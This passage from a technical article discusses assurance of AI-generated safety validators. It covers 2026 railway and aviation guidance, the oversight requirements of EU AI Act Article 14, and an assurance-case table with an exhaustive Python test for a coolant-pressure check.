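In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) is more open to the tools. He distinguishes struggles that help people produce a good safety argument from those they have to overcome. He thinks engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but may in future have to justify not using it. A presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) makes the more modest case that language models can, with little effort, look for weaknesses in long, informal arguments that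 people have written.

Companies could test the disagreement by having one group of engineers write validators and another review generated ones, with both groups working from the same rules with planted ambiguities. The review figures that Lecomte and Germain have promised would give part of the answer, but they won't show how many errors the reviewers missed unless someone plants errors beforehand.

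### Guidance in 2026

Most of the new guidance on AI concerns trained models that operate inside a product. A generated validator is ordinary code, so the existing software standards apply to it. In European aviation, the relevant guidance is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which the European regulator, EASA, has largely harmonized with the guidance of its American counterpart, the FAA.

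An April 2026 draft amendment to the railway standard, EN 50716, gives the most specific guidance on AI as a development tool. The draft, which appears on iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* page, adds no new technical requirements. It says that AI can be part of a tool in any of the three classes. For cloud-based tools that change over time, it advises companies to record the model and data versions and to consider keeping local copies. It also says that the standard's table of software architecture techniques, which has an entry for AI, doesn't apply directly to support tools or to producing source code. National committees could comment until 26 June 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027.

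Other bodies have concentrated on different questions:

- EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. They concern the trustworthiness of AI systems that the industry puts into use.
- The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Graydon and Lehman quote its suggestion that AI could generate documents for certification, and their survey found no good evidence that this works.
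- SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have spent several years on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aeronautical products that contain machine learning.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI inside safety functions and also AI that helps people develop them, which includes writing a validator. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on that output too much, override it, and stop the system.

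The article probably doesn't apply to `coolant_ok`, because the Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce an output, and this function only makes fixed comparisons. It could apply to a language model that judged each coolant reading while a power station was running, because safety components in the supply of electricity can be high-risk. The Act's introduction gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure.

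Lecomte and Germain cite Article 14 as context for their work, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for railways, aircraft and road vehicles to sector legislation. Their proposal to log each of the model's suggestions with the solver's verdict is still useful, because it lets a reviewer see which errors the solver caught.

### An assurance argument for the coolant check

An *assurance case* is a structured set of claims and arguments, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular environment, as Hunter and Cohen (2024) define it. Suppose `coolant_ok` checks the plant's log every night, an engineer reads the report in the morning, and a separate pressure switch protects the pump. The main claim is that the report lists every record that breaks the coolant rule. It depends on six smaller claims:

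| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has interpreted the rule correctly | signed decisions: the limits pass, the pressure is gauge pressure, there is no grace period, a blank reading fails | the manual's author may have meant something else |
| `p1` holds the coolant's gauge pressure in kilopascals | the data description, and a comparison with a calibrated gauge | someone may replace the sensor without reporting it |
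| The code applies the rule as interpreted | independent review, and a test of every possible reading | the reviewer and the tester may share a misreading |
| The log is complete | a count of 86,400 records per day | the logger may repeat an old value when the sensor stops |
| The program that runs is the one people reviewed | a fingerprint of the file, and a fixed version of Python | someone may bypass the comparison |
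| The evidence stays valid | the change procedure | the procedure works only if people report changes |

Testing every possible reading sounds expensive, but this rule needs very few. If the sensor reports whole kilopascals from 0 to 400, there are 401 possible values plus a blank, each with the pump on or off, which makes 804 cases:

```python
readings = [None] + list(range(401))
on  = [p for p in readings if coolant_ok({"pump_on": True,  "p1": p})]
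off = [p for p in readings if coolant_ok({"pump_on": False, "p1": p})]

print(on == list(range(150, 221)))   # True: only 150 to 220 pass
print(off == readings)               # True: everything passes
```

All six faulty functions fail this test. `wrong_field` crashes because the records contain no oil pressure. Because the test covers every case, we don't need a statistical bound on the function's error rate. The tester still has to write the expected results, so the test can't reveal that the limits or the unit are wrong.

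None of the test records could establish whether the sensor measures gauge or absolute pressure, but a technician can check by opening the line to the air while the pump is off. A gauge sensor will read about 0 kPa and an absolute sensor about 101 kPa. The check takes a few minutes and would expose a mix-up between the two, which makes every verdict unreliable.

None of the six claims depends on how good the language model is. The company should still record the model, its version and the prompt. If an engineer later finds that the model misread a unit, she can use that record to find other validators that may have the same fault. The supplier at La Milesse had no procedure for passing on such findings.

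The doubt about repeated values is the hardest to remove. If the sensor fails and the logger keeps writing 185, the log has the right number of records and they all pass. The coolant rule doesn't cover this, so even a perfect translation would miss the fault. The plant needs another rule, for example that the reading must change at least once an hour while the pump runs. An engineer who knows the sensor has to decide whether an hour is right.
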